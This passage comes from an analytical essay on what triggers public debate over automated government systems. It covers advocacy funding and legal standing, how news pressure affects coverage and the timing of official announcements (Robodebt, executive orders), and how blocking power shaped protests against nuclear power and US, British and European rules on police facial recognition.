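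Grants cover only part of the cost, though. Lawyers in the Idaho home-care case worked 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that time would be worth $400,000, compared with at least $40,000 spent on experts. A researcher who looked only at payments would miss most of the resources behind the case.

In Idaho, such an effort won a settlement guaranteeing that people whose budgets the algorithm had cut would continue to receive their original amounts. But it took years, as did every case in Johnson and colleagues' collection in which a court or regulator forced an organisation to stop. A group that can afford to file a lawsuit may therefore run out of money before the case ends.

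Investigations also take time. Amnesty's Danish inquiry lasted about two years (GIJN's *How We Did It*), and Lighthouse Reports' Swedish one took even longer. A useful second measure is therefore the number of staff who can work on automated decisions for a long period. A large charity with nobody assigned to the subject may have less relevant capacity than a group of five specialists.

National totals can also mislead because the money crosses borders. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, gave $200,000 for the two years from September 2024 to the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports cases across Europe. Amnesty's investigators brought outside expertise to Denmark, and a UN official intervened in The Hague. A small country with few advocacy groups may be able to get help from abroad if someone in the country knows whom to ask.

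### Who may sue

The rules on standing, meaning who may bring a case, can matter more than money. SyRI's targets did not know officials had flagged them, so few could have sued. The court let the organisations challenge the legislation without presenting an individual victim. If Dutch law had required one, the coalition might have spent years looking for someone who could prove SyRI had selected them.

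Such a case is also harder for a government to avoid. In the Masterton case, the Australian government had reduced the debt to zero. The Dutch government could not do the same because the claimants were challenging the law itself. It could have repealed the law, but that would have given them what they wanted.

But even a successful case of this kind may bring no money to the people affected. The SyRI claimants sought an end to the system, not compensation. Individual lawsuits can bring payments, though often only to those who sue. Johnson and colleagues report that in Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's care, three claimants received a total of $460,000 and hundreds of others in a similar position got no compensation.

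Capacity also depends on the law on access to documents. According to Zajko, Rotterdam gave journalists details of a fraud model with 315 variables when it faced possible court action under freedom of information law. Sweden's agency refused similar requests. Even a skilled organisation may be unable to show anything if officials can keep the records secret, so capacity depends partly on the country and not only on its advocacy groups.

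To compare the countries, a researcher could record five things for each: the money available for such cases, the number of specialist staff, whether organisations may sue without a victim, how long agencies take to release records, and whether groups for claimants work with groups for privacy. Combining these into a single score would hide too much, because a country with wealthy groups and no right to sue could score the same as one with poor groups and generous rules, even though the groups would behave quite differently.

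### Whether scandals create the groups

Scandals may produce strong advocacy groups, rather than the reverse. A scandal attracts donors, recruits and journalists, so a country that has had one will later appear to have impressive organisations. Using the current strength of Dutch groups to explain the SyRI debate therefore risks mistaking an effect for a cause.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Several members of the SyRI coalition set up a permanent body, the Privacy Coalition, in 2022, two years after the judgment. By then, a growing alliance already opposed a new data-sharing bill that critics called "Super-SyRI". The effect seems to have reached other countries too. Amnesty published its report on the Dutch childcare scandal in October 2021 and started investigating Denmark in May 2022.

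Even the grant for the SyRI case cannot have prompted the lawsuit. The Digital Freedom Fund made its first grants in mid-2018, according to its *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025), and the coalition had already filed its claim in March. The money may have paid for a better case and more publicity.

But in the Dutch case at least, organised groups helped to cause the debate and then grew because of it. The organisations came together in late 2016, when SyRI had attracted almost no public attention and the childcare scandal had not yet broken. Their requests and lawsuit preceded most of the coverage.

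But the main organisations, FNV and the jurists' group, had existed for decades, and they did not prevent parliament from passing the law in silence in 2013. Having resources was evidently not enough. Somebody also had to notice SyRI, persuade a trade union and a claimants' council that it concerned them, and find a legal argument. A count of budgets and staff would have been much the same in 2013 as in 2016, so it would have missed this change.

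To separate cause from effect, a researcher should measure advocacy groups' capacity in the year before outsiders discovered a system, not after the debate. The Digital Freedom Fund's files could allow a further test. Some applicants presumably just missed getting funded. If their cases led to less debate than those of similar groups that just succeeded, the difference would be hard to attribute to an earlier scandal, because both sets of groups had already found a system they wanted to fight.

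## Checking the timing of a release

The date of an announcement may matter even where the news media and advocacy groups stay the same, since an announcement that starts an argument in a quiet news week could go unnoticed in a busy one.

Timing can affect debate in three ways, which a researcher should test separately because they can have opposite effects. Other news can draw attention away from a story. A recent scandal can make people quicker to see the next system as a threat. A crisis or a large event can give officials a reason for a system that people would otherwise question. A sports tournament, for example, might both fill the news and give the police a reason to install cameras.

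### Whether other news crowds a story out

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier they had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, and its victims received American government relief, while the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

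Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. It measured how busy the news was by the minutes that evening bulletins gave to their top three stories, a measure it calls news pressure. Most bulletins last half an hour, so more time for the top stories leaves less for everything else. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson in 1995, the top three stories took up an average of 16 and a half minutes.

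When the top three stories took 2.4 minutes longer, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by 4 percentage points, and the chance that its victims received relief fell by 3. During the Olympics, these chances fell by 5 and 6 points. These are large effects, because the networks covered only about 10% of the disasters and about 20% received relief. The Olympic calendar doesn't affect how many people a flood kills, so the most plausible explanation is that the Games displaced the coverage and officials responded to what was on television.

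Across all disasters, coverage is unlikely to have raised the chance of relief by more than 16 percentage points. The effect was probably much larger for disasters that the networks would cover only when little else was happening. The estimate for those is around 70 points, though with a wide margin of error.

News pressure also helps to explain when American presidents face scandals. Between 1977 and 2008 the Washington Post described 28 controversies about the president or the executive branch as scandals on its front page. A scandal is itself big news, so it makes the week busier. A president in trouble may also create news as a distraction, as critics accused Bill Clinton of doing when he ordered military strikes during the Monica Lewinsky affair. These effects could explain why the raw figures show slightly more new scandals in busy weeks, when the theory predicts the opposite.

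Hurricanes and plane crashes fill the news at times that neither presidents nor scandals determine, so if new scandals are rarer in those weeks, the busy news is the likely reason. In an analysis using 27 such events, including mass shootings and the sudden deaths of celebrities, the raw result reverses, and busier news makes a new scandal less likely. The estimated chance of a new scandal in one slow news week in March 1992 was 10.5%. News as heavy as that after Princess Diana's death would have cut it to 3.6%.

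The method assumes that disasters affect scandals only by filling the news, but opposition politicians might also hold back after a mass shooting out of respect. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the data cover only 28 scandals and one newspaper. But the effect is in the same direction as in the disaster relief study, which used a different outcome and far more cases.

### Whether officials choose busy days

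If busy news periods protect governments, their staff have a reason to schedule releases during them. Staff can anticipate an Olympics but not an earthquake, so deliberate timing should show up only around predictable events.

*Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) tests this on 1,647 executive orders that US presidents signed between 1979 and 2016. These orders direct the government without a vote in Congress, and the president decides when to sign them. When the other party controlled Congress, an extra five minutes of news pressure on the following day was associated with a 2.3 percentage point increase in the chance of an order, from a baseline of about 10%. The pattern disappeared when the president's own party controlled Congress and criticism was less likely.

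The orders tended to come just before predictable news, such as sport or campaign events. They were no more common around earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings. The researchers' VoxEU article reports no such timing for orders that the White House had announced to the press in advance and so was obviously not trying to hide.

*Attack When the World Is Not Watching* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2015) found a similar pattern in Israeli attacks between 2000 and 2011, which were more likely the day before other stories dominated American television news. This held only for attacks with a higher risk of killing civilians, and only in years of less intense fighting, when Israel had more freedom to choose a date. Palestinian attacks did not follow this pattern.

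The next day's news mattered more than the same day's, even though American networks ran about twice as many stories on the day of an Israeli attack as on the day after. The later reports more often showed funerals and told the victims' personal stories, so governments may worry more about the kind of coverage than the amount. For an automated welfare system, the equivalent would be the first interviews with people sent incorrect debt notices. These interviews usually appear well after the launch.

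These studies find patterns across hundreds of decisions, but they cannot show why an official chose a particular date. Even with five more minutes of competing news, the chance of an executive order rises only from about 10% to about 12%, so most signing dates probably have little to do with the news.

Governments also sometimes want attention. US drone strikes in Pakistan appear to have been less likely during major US news events, perhaps because leaders wanted coverage of successful strikes. Alan Tudge's office sought publicity for its welfare crackdown before Robodebt became an embarrassment. A researcher who assumes that every government wants to launch systems quietly will misinterpret some release dates.

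### Robodebt's quiet January

Robodebt became a national story in the weeks around New Year 2017, during the Australian summer holidays. Kathryn Campbell, who then ran the Department of Human Services, thought the season had made matters worse. In *Why Delivery Matters*, her prepared notes for a speech to public servants on 26 September 2018, she wrote that there was not much other news in early January and that the story "ran hot" until 26 January. The public administration institute that hosted her later published the same passage in a collection of speeches (IPAA, 2018).

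She was blunter in the speech itself. *Campbell explains joke to IPAA about Robodebt*, in The Canberra Times, quotes her advice to "try not to roll things out in January", when a story can become the only headline. She had kept thinking, "where are those cricketers when you need them doing something naughty?" Neither written version includes the joke, so a researcher who relied on the official text would miss her most candid remark about timing. The Canberra Times also reports an answer she gave when the royal commission asked about the speech, but it concerned a different part, about how she and Tudge had worked on the debt letters themselves.

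Campbell's joke was a complaint about bad timing, and nothing in it suggests that anyone had chosen the timing. The mass notices had begun in September, so her department had not really launched the scheme in January. Unanswered notices took time to turn into debts and demands from debt collectors, so complaints would probably have built up around the New Year whatever else was in the news.

Tudge, the scheme's main defender, was also abroad for the holidays when the criticism grew. According to Coatney, the political adviser Kerry Pinkstone told the prime minister that Tudge's absence had "let the story run too long", although his later interviews had calmed things a little. In January, then, critics faced little competition from other news and little reply from the minister, and it is hard to tell which helped them more.

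Campbell's speech describes two other changes her department made in January, which allow a rough comparison. In 2013 it moved about 90,000 single parents to a different benefit. The government had promised they could keep a concession card, but a standard paragraph in their letters told them to stop using it. In early January the media reported that the government had broken its promise. Fewer than 100 of the 90,000 parents called the department, so this seems to be a fairly small problem that received a lot of attention in a quiet month.

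The other change took effect on 1 January 2017, just as the Robodebt story was growing. The government tightened the limits on how much pensioners could own, and expected about 370,000 of them to lose some or all of their pension. The department had tested its letters on members of the public, and its spokesman had appeared on many radio phone-in programmes beforehand. According to Campbell, people kept arguing about the policy but did not criticise how the department carried it out.

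The pension change came from the same department in the same month as Robodebt, with the same amount of competing news. Hundreds of thousands of people lost money, but only Robodebt became a scandal about administration. A quiet news period probably helped the story get coverage but was not enough to produce it. Pensioners who lost money could see that the department had applied a published rule, while Robodebt's victims had often received bills for money they did not owe. Campbell was describing her own department's success, however, so her account needs checking against newspapers from that month.

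Eisensee and Strömberg offer some support for her view of January. When they left out the disasters that coincided with the busiest third of each year's news, they found an effect at least as large, so quiet periods seem to help minor stories get covered. But Robodebt was hardly a minor story by January. The holidays may have brought the national argument forward by some weeks, but it would probably have happened anyway.

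### The refund announced on a Friday

On a Friday afternoon in 2020, the Australian government announced that it would refund A$721 million to people who had received false debts. Journalists complained about the timing. Coatney quotes a Guardian Australia live blog that called Friday afternoons a dumping ground for embarrassing announcements. Peter van Onselen, a commentator at The Australian, thought the government had calculated that newspapers would treat the story as old by the time they prepared their next weekday editions.

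Governments are known to time announcements to avoid attention. Djourelova and Durante recount that David Gergen, who worked on communications for Ronald Reagan, recommended releasing news at 4 p.m. on a Friday if one did not want people to notice it. They also describe the "Grid", a diary of forthcoming political, cultural and sporting events that Tony Blair's government used to plan its announcements. Jo Moore, an adviser in that government, wrote on the morning of the September 11 attacks that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury".

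But such admissions are rare, and a single Friday announcement is weak evidence of deliberate timing. If a government picked working days at random, about a fifth of its announcements would fall on a Friday. Suppose a researcher listed 20 embarrassing announcements and found that ten came on Fridays. Chance alone would produce ten or more only about three times in a thousand, so the researcher could reasonably suspect deliberate timing. They would still have to check the government's good news, because if half of that also came out on Fridays, the pattern might just reflect the government's weekly routine.

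For a single case, internal planning diaries and drafts of the press release would be much better evidence. They could show whether officials considered other dates, or whether a court deadline left them no choice.

If the Friday announcement was meant to hide the refunds, it does not seem to have worked well, since the timing itself became a story. But Coatney was looking for journalists' comments about journalism, so her sample would include complaints about the timing, and it does not show how many people heard about the refunds. Australians had also been arguing about Robodebt for more than three years by then, so the timing might have reduced coverage for a day, but it could not have ended the debate.

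### After a recent scandal

People who have just lived through a scandal may be alert to the next one, or they may be tired of the subject. Research on other kinds of news gives some support to both.

Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether television networks lost interest after covering a disaster, and found that networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. By contrast, after an American presidential scandal, the risk of another grew only slowly for about two years and then rose steeply.

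These findings may be compatible. An editor who has just covered an earthquake has experts to call and an audience that understands the subject, so a second earthquake is easy to report. A new presidential scandal usually concerns something different, and the reporters and opposition politicians who would pursue it may be busy or weary after the last one. If so, a scandal over one system should prepare people mainly for similar systems. Ireland's exam grades fit this well, because people there objected to the planned model after seeing similar ones fail in Britain.

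The different reactions to the Dutch and Swedish IP checks on unemployed people are harder to explain by timing. The Dutch checks became public two and a half years after the childcare benefits scandal came to a head, and the Swedish ones in the summer after journalists exposed the fraud scores. Yet only the Dutch checks caused an early outcry.

A recent scandal about a similar system was therefore not enough to start a debate in Sweden. The Swedish scandal may have been too small, since an agency lost only one piece of software, while the Dutch scandal brought down a government. But the Dutch agency had also collected its data through secret cookies, which would have made news in any year. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

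A better test would follow many systems in two countries, the first with a scandal and the second without. Suppose the average time from discovery to sustained debate in the first country fell from 14 months before the scandal to 4 months after it. In the second country, it fell from 14 months to 10 over the same period, perhaps because journalists everywhere had learned more about algorithms. The scandal could then account for a fall of about 6 months, the 10-month fall in the first country minus the 4-month fall in the second. If news of the scandal had also alarmed people in the second country, the true effect would be larger.

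### Crises that justify a system

A crisis fills the news and also changes what the opposition wants to say. The data on presidential scandals can be used to estimate the second effect because they include the president's approval rating among the opposition party's supporters. In September 2003, only 16% of Democrats approved of George W. Bush, and the leak of a CIA officer's name soon became a scandal. The model's estimated chance of a new scandal under those conditions was 52%. It would have been 11% if Democratic approval had been 80%, the level it reached after the September 11 attacks.

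This is a simulation of scandals of every kind, but it suggests that a national emergency could protect a new surveillance system even in a week with little other news, because opposition politicians would see less to gain from attacking it. The protection should fade as the opposition's supporters turn against the government again.

The pandemic made it easy to introduce grading algorithms in Britain in 2020, but students did not accept lower grades, even though the emergency was still going on when they got their results.

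The justification for an algorithm was much the same in 2021, but the four governments did not use one. The memory of a recent scandal seems to have mattered more than the crisis, though the governments had also had a year to find an alternative.

Officials may also use a crisis or other event to introduce a system they already wanted. A researcher can check whether they had proposed the system earlier, whether its rules mention the event, and whether they switched it off afterwards. If the plans are older than the crisis, the crisis was probably more an opportunity than a reason. Distraction should reduce coverage of unrelated stories too, while a justification should affect only the systems that officials can connect to the event.

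### Busy weeks and silent years

Busy periods in the news last for days or weeks, but a debate can start years after a deployment. Swedes didn't argue about the fraud scores for at least eleven years, and many weeks in that time must have been quiet, so other news cannot explain the whole delay. The scores stayed out of the news because hardly anyone outside the authorities knew enough to write about them.

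News congestion can therefore matter only once there is a story to report. A difference of a few weeks is a noticeable part of the roughly six months between Robodebt's online launch and a national debate, but it is negligible for the Swedish scores. Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet, not officials, also decided when to publish the Swedish story, and journalists can choose a quiet week for a story that a government might have released in a busy one.

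The type of harm may matter far more than the date. Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a blog post about the disaster relief study, explains that a disaster during the busiest news needs six times as many casualties as one during the quietest to have the same chance of relief. But Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that for every person a volcano kills, a drought must kill 40,000 to have the same chance of television coverage. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one concerns relief and the other coverage, but the second is far larger. A drought kills slowly and over a wide area, without a dramatic moment to film, and most harm from automated welfare decisions is probably closer to that than to the harm from a volcano.

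Products that launch in several countries on the same day would allow a cleaner test of timing. The July 2023 launch of World's iris-scanning project might be suitable. A researcher could measure the airtime of the top three stories on each country's main evening bulletin in the weeks after the launch, and record how long the first critical report and any sustained debate took to appear. Local disasters would be the most useful source of variation because they fill the news in only one country and the company could not have planned around them. If countries with busier news produced their first critical reports later but were just as likely to have a debate within a year, timing would explain the delay but have little effect on whether a debate happened.

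## Checking who can stop a system: facial recognition

Other news can delay a debate, but somebody also needs a reason to start one. A campaign takes months of work, and few people will do it if they see no chance of success. If a city council can forbid its police to use a system, campaigners have councillors to persuade, journalists have a vote to report and the police have to defend the system in public. Complaining may seem pointless when nobody outside the police can stop it. If this is right, similar systems provoke more debate in some countries than in others because the laws there give critics a better chance of stopping them.

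Facial recognition is a useful test of the claim because police forces in many countries use similar software under very different kinds of control. But the claim is much older than the software, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on nuclear power.

### Anti-nuclear movements in four countries

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. In the early years, similar alliances of industry and officials promoted nuclear power in all four countries, yet the protests differed. Kitschelt looked for the reason in the "political opportunity structure", the openings a political system gives to outsiders.

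*Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) describes the scheme in two steps. The first is to assess how easily critics can get their demands into decision-making. Access is more open where there are more parties and groups to voice demands, the legislature is independent of the government, many interest groups compete for influence, and new demands can attract a workable coalition. The second is to assess how well the state can carry out its decisions. A state is weaker in this sense if its administration is decentralised, its control over the economy is limited and its courts are independent.

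| Country | Access for critics | State's capacity to act | Expected method of protest | Expected changes in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Working within institutions | Large |
| United States | Open | Weak | Working within institutions | Small |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Small |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation | Small |

Kitschelt expected people in closed political systems to protest more angrily and to question the state itself, not to stay silent, so his theory is more about how people argue than about whether they do.

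He also thought other researchers had overestimated the courts. No appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a licence to build or run a nuclear plant, so opponents could more realistically aim for delay. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German opponents used the courts and the federal system to slow the expansion of nuclear power, while Swiss citizens' groups used direct democracy.

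Honda's main criticism is that the scheme is too static. A country's institutions may stay the same for decades while protest rises and falls. Later researchers therefore added factors that change faster, such as whether a movement has allies in an established party.

### Protest after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 gave people in several countries the same reason to protest at the same time. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) counted anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, as reported in one national newspaper from each. Average radiation doses differed between the countries, but in the first weeks nobody could reliably tell which areas the fallout had affected most.

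Protest surged in West Germany and rose more modestly in Switzerland. France had slightly more protests but no significant rise in participation, and nothing changed in the Netherlands. Germans demonstrated in Saarbrücken against the French power station at Cattenom, which the French did not protest against.

The German movement was already fighting a planned reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The Social Democrats opposed the plant too. When the federal government said there was no acute danger, several state and local governments contradicted it by closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables. French officials claimed the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and almost nobody with any authority challenged them.

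The Dutch government was about to choose sites for two new power stations but, with an election approaching, postponed the decision. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. A country may therefore be quiet because critics can threaten its government, which gives way before they need to protest.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared public opinion in eight countries with how far each had carried out its nuclear plans. The table's second column gives nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 as a percentage of the share planned in 1974. The other columns give the percentage of people who thought the risks of nuclear energy unacceptable minus the percentage who thought it worthwhile. The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

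| Country | Share of plan achieved | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 132% | 12 points | 6 points |
| France | 103% | 2 points | −3 points |
| Switzerland | 84% | −2 points | 10 points |
| West Germany | 72% | 11 points | 19 points |
| United Kingdom | 44% | −32 points | 1 point |
| Netherlands | 11% | 26 points | 27 points |
| Italy | 0% | −24 points | 46 points |
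| Denmark | 0% | −3 points | 49 points |

In 1978 the Belgians and the French were more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes and the Italians. By 1987 the order had reversed. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that attitudes mostly followed the success of the opposition, and that people who found they could not stop nuclear power came to see it as a fact of life. If that also happens with automated systems, people who tell a survey they are content with police cameras may have accepted them because earlier opposition failed.

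But the evidence for this order of events is weaker than it appears in the table. Opinion was measured only twice, so Italians may have turned against nuclear power first, perhaps after Chernobyl, and then forced the closures. Britain's programme shrank mainly because of the industry's own problems, so its critics had won very little.

Other studies also suggest that the relationship is less simple. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined 18 wealthy countries and found that which openings mattered depended on what a movement wanted. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* argues that neither critical public opinion nor large protests were enough to change policy.

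The claim has the most difficulty explaining how movements begin. *Are Protestors Opportunists?* classifies dozens of movements by whether they had each of four kinds of political opportunity, and lists the American anti-nuclear movement of the early 1970s as having none. In the late 1970s the French anti-nuclear movement was the largest in Europe, despite facing one of the most closed political systems. It shrank to almost nothing after the Socialists took office in 1981 and kept the nuclear programme. People evidently began arguing without much chance of winning, so for nuclear power that chance seems to explain how long an argument lasts better than whether it starts.

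### Bans by American city councils

Thousands of American towns and cities have their own police force and an elected council that can pass local laws. WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* notes that no federal law covers the technology. Campaigners therefore have good reason to start locally, where a few votes may be enough to stop a system.

In 2019, San Francisco passed the first ban on city agencies using facial recognition. According to the German Marshall Fund, the sheriff and the district attorney can ask the city's legislature for exemptions, and the ban does not cover information that officials receive inadvertently. It also does not stop the police from asking a neighbouring city or a federal agency to run a search for them.

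Many smaller police forces rely on such help anyway. The digital-rights group EFF therefore advises cities to ban their staff from using facial recognition results as well as the software. Boston tried to do this in June 2020, during the nationwide protests against police violence, by banning officials from obtaining an analysis from a third party.

Even so, some police forces saw ways to keep using facial recognition. According to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), the office of the Boston councillor who wrote the city's ban confirmed that police there might still have access through other agencies. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, said her department could use information from outside agencies and businesses, but Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the city's law contained no such exception.

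The bans spread quickly and then almost stopped. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans on police use by the end of 2020, five more municipalities in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. That count omits Anchorage, Alaska, which voted for a near-total ban in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

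Councils could pass these laws before 2019 and still could in 2022, so their blocking power made the bans possible but does not explain their timing. San Francisco's example and the protests of 2020 plausibly explain the rise in bans. The later decline came as crime rose and the technology's developers lobbied harder, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022).

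States then became more important, and many set conditions on the technology's use instead of banning it. The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021) reports that at least seven states had limited government use by May 2021. Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025) counts 15 that had limited police use by the end of 2024. A year later, the industry's own count, in the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), was 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically about the technology.

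The two counts may define a relevant law differently, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that states repealed their laws. Oregon's 2017 law, for example, covers only police body cameras. Not all 23 local laws are bans. A researcher comparing the United States with another country should list each law and what it forbids.

The list of US states that ban live facial recognition by police depends on the definition. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* names Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia as states that forbid their police to identify or track people in real time. *Project Dystopia*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds Maine and Utah.

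### Why some places changed their minds

A council that can ban a system can also allow it again. The New Orleans city council voted 6–1 in 2020 to ban facial recognition. EPIC (2022) reports that the police had by then admitted hiding their use of it from the council for years. In July 2022 the council reversed the ban by 4–2, according to CPO Magazine.

The city had led the country in murders in the first half of that year, and the mayor supported the change, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). The association represents companies that sell security technology, so it had an interest in presenting the reversal as part of a trend. Metz explains in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* that officers could now ask a superior for permission to use facial recognition when investigating violent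 crimes.

EPIC and a coalition of other groups had urged the council to keep the ban. They had the same opportunity to influence the council as in 2020 and probably at least as much experience, but local politics had changed more than the rules had, and they lost.

Something similar happened in Virginia. Police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had used Clearview AI without telling city leaders, which prompted the state in 2021 to ban local police from using facial recognition. In 2022, the state replaced the ban with a set of rules.

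In the American system, many bodies can say no, which makes it easier to block a police facial recognition system but also easier to block a ban. In West Lafayette, Indiana, the council advanced a ban by only 5–4, and the mayor promised to veto it, according to Biometric Update's *Red or blue, US communities want brakes on government use*.

By 2026 even San Francisco had changed direction, as Sturm (2026) describes in *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It*. In July the city's legislators were preparing to consider a large bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to Bultman (2026) in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*.

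Other Californian cities were moving the opposite way on a related technology, cameras that read number plates. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) reports that several cities near San Francisco had dropped Flock, a supplier of these cameras, and that San Francisco's own contract comes up for renewal in February 2027. San Diego's council voted in November 2026 to remove its number-plate cameras and "smart" streetlights after several members changed their minds, according to *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026).

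These contracts may themselves affect debate, because a renewal date forces a council to decide even if nobody has organised a campaign, and gives critics a date to prepare for. A city that owns its software outright may never face such a date. Researchers comparing places should therefore record when somebody next had to approve the system, as well as who could approve it.

### A city law that the police went around

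New Orleans also shows that a law may do little when the people it binds ignore it. Its 2022 rules allowed facial recognition in some investigations but banned its use as a "surveillance tool". In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that the police had secretly received live matches for two years from Project NOLA, a private organisation run by a former officer.

*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes the arrangement between the police and Project NOLA, a private organisation with about 5,000 cameras. The newer cameras can alert Project NOLA's staff when a person on a watchlist passes. Officers contacted the staff by phone, text and email. Project NOLA had no contract with the police department and, because it is private, was not subject to many of the public records and privacy rules that apply to government.

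The system played a part in dozens of arrests, but the police did not tell the people they arrested that it had been used. According to the German Marshall Fund, most of the strictest American bans let individuals sue or claim damages if officials violate them. As with SyRI, that right is of little use to people who do not know that software picked them out.

After the revelation, the council considered but declined to pass a law that would have endorsed Project NOLA. The police had said they were pausing the arrangement, but emails that privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained under public records law show officers still sending photographs to the organisation in November 2025, about seven months into the pause. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint, saying that sending a photograph did not count as using facial recognition.

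Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the technology. His conclusion that the practice continued into 2026 is an inference, because the department released no later records, but the November emails are strong evidence for the earlier period. The council formally had blocking power throughout, but the department decided what counted as a breach.

In Chicago and Detroit, by contrast, no council had to vote. According to Stanley, both cities invested in live recognition but never switched it on, because they realised how much opposition it would cause. This is the reverse of what Crenson found in Gary, where people stayed quiet because they anticipated U.S. Steel's reaction. The most effective opposition may therefore leave little trace, since there is no ban to count and little argument to report.

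### Britain's court case

British city councils do not run the police, so critics of facial recognition have to persuade ministers, Parliament or a judge. They persuaded the Court of Appeal in the 2020 Bridges case, which concerned live facial recognition in South Wales. *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law* (Kuhlmann, 2024) explains that the court found the rules too vague about whom the police could put on a watchlist and how they should choose where to put the cameras.

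Police forces kept using facial recognition after the ruling, because a force can answer an objection to vague rules by writing clearer ones. The German Marshall Fund's brief, from about a year later, still lists forces in London, Leicestershire and South Wales as users. London's police had to announce locations online in advance, put up signs and have officers available to talk to the public. These duties make the system more visible, which may encourage people to object, but they do not let anybody refuse a deployment.

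The Dutch court's decision on SyRI also left room for a better law, but the government had little reason to write one for a system that found hardly any fraud. A police force that thinks its cameras help it catch suspects has much more reason to fix the rules and keep using them.

Central control also gives campaigners fewer attempts. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of persuading any one authority. If councils decide independently, campaigns in 20 American cities would have about a 64% chance of winning at least once, while a campaign aimed at one national government would have a 5% chance. In practice, councils watch one another, so a first victory probably makes the second easier.

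But a city's ban applies only in that city, so the two dozen or so American municipal bans left most of the country's police forces unaffected. A single British law, by contrast, could cover a whole country. News coverage of the bans can make the United States look more restrictive than it is.

A simpler explanation for Britain is that people there mind surveillance less. Emily Taylor, interviewed by Jefferson (2019) in *The Promise and Perils of Facial Recognition Technology*, said that visitors from countries such as Germany are often shocked by how little the British worry about their cameras. Tolerant voters and weak blocking power would both make a ban less likely, so we cannot tell from Britain alone which matters more.

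### European law and who has to act first

In most American cities, the police can start using facial recognition unless somebody forbids it. European law puts more of the burden on the state. Kuhlmann explains that under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, officials can limit a right only if a specific law allows it, and that this law must specify who may process people's faces and for what purpose. The EU's directive on police data allows biometric identification only where it is "strictly necessary". Her chapter appeared a few months before the EU's AI Act came into force. The Act adds its own limits on live facial recognition by police.

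A government that needs a new law has to put a bill before parliament, which gives critics a text to examine and a scheduled vote. In theory, this should start arguments earlier than in the United States, where a city may not learn about its police force's software until years later. But a bill can also pass without debate, as the law behind SyRI did in the Dutch parliament.

Kuhlmann counts eleven EU countries that were already using facial recognition, mostly in local trials. Police there mainly used it to compare a suspect's photograph against a database. She thinks such searches interfere with rights much less than live scanning, because live cameras capture everyone who walks past, including people unconnected to any crime.

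Critics also need an argument that judges will accept, and poor accuracy is a surprisingly weak one. American government tests of people walking through a sports venue found that leading algorithms were between 36% and 87% accurate, depending on where the cameras were. Even results like these might not persuade the EU's Court of Justice, which rejects a measure as unsuitable only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The court accepted the automated screening of air passengers despite a substantial number of false alarms, partly because staff check the results.

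An argument about scale is more likely to succeed. The same court has repeatedly ruled against laws that made phone and internet companies keep everybody's traffic data, even to fight serious crime. It allows this when the law limits it to certain people, places or periods. But those places can include airports, stations and areas with a lot of serious crime, so a similar ruling on facial recognition could still leave cameras in many of the busiest parts of a city.

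Critics in Europe may therefore find it easier to get a system limited than banned. A researcher who records only whether a court stopped a system would miss much of what lawsuits achieve.

### Power that nobody used

Authorities that can block a system often don't, and often nobody demands that they do, which suggests that the power to block is not enough to start a debate.

Sweden's data protection authority provides the closest comparison, because it treated two systems very differently. In 2019 it fined a school for testing facial recognition to record attendance, even though the pupils and their parents had agreed. This was its first fine under the GDPR, according to the German Marshall Fund. Yet it did not look into the Social Insurance Agency's fraud scores until journalists exposed them five years later.

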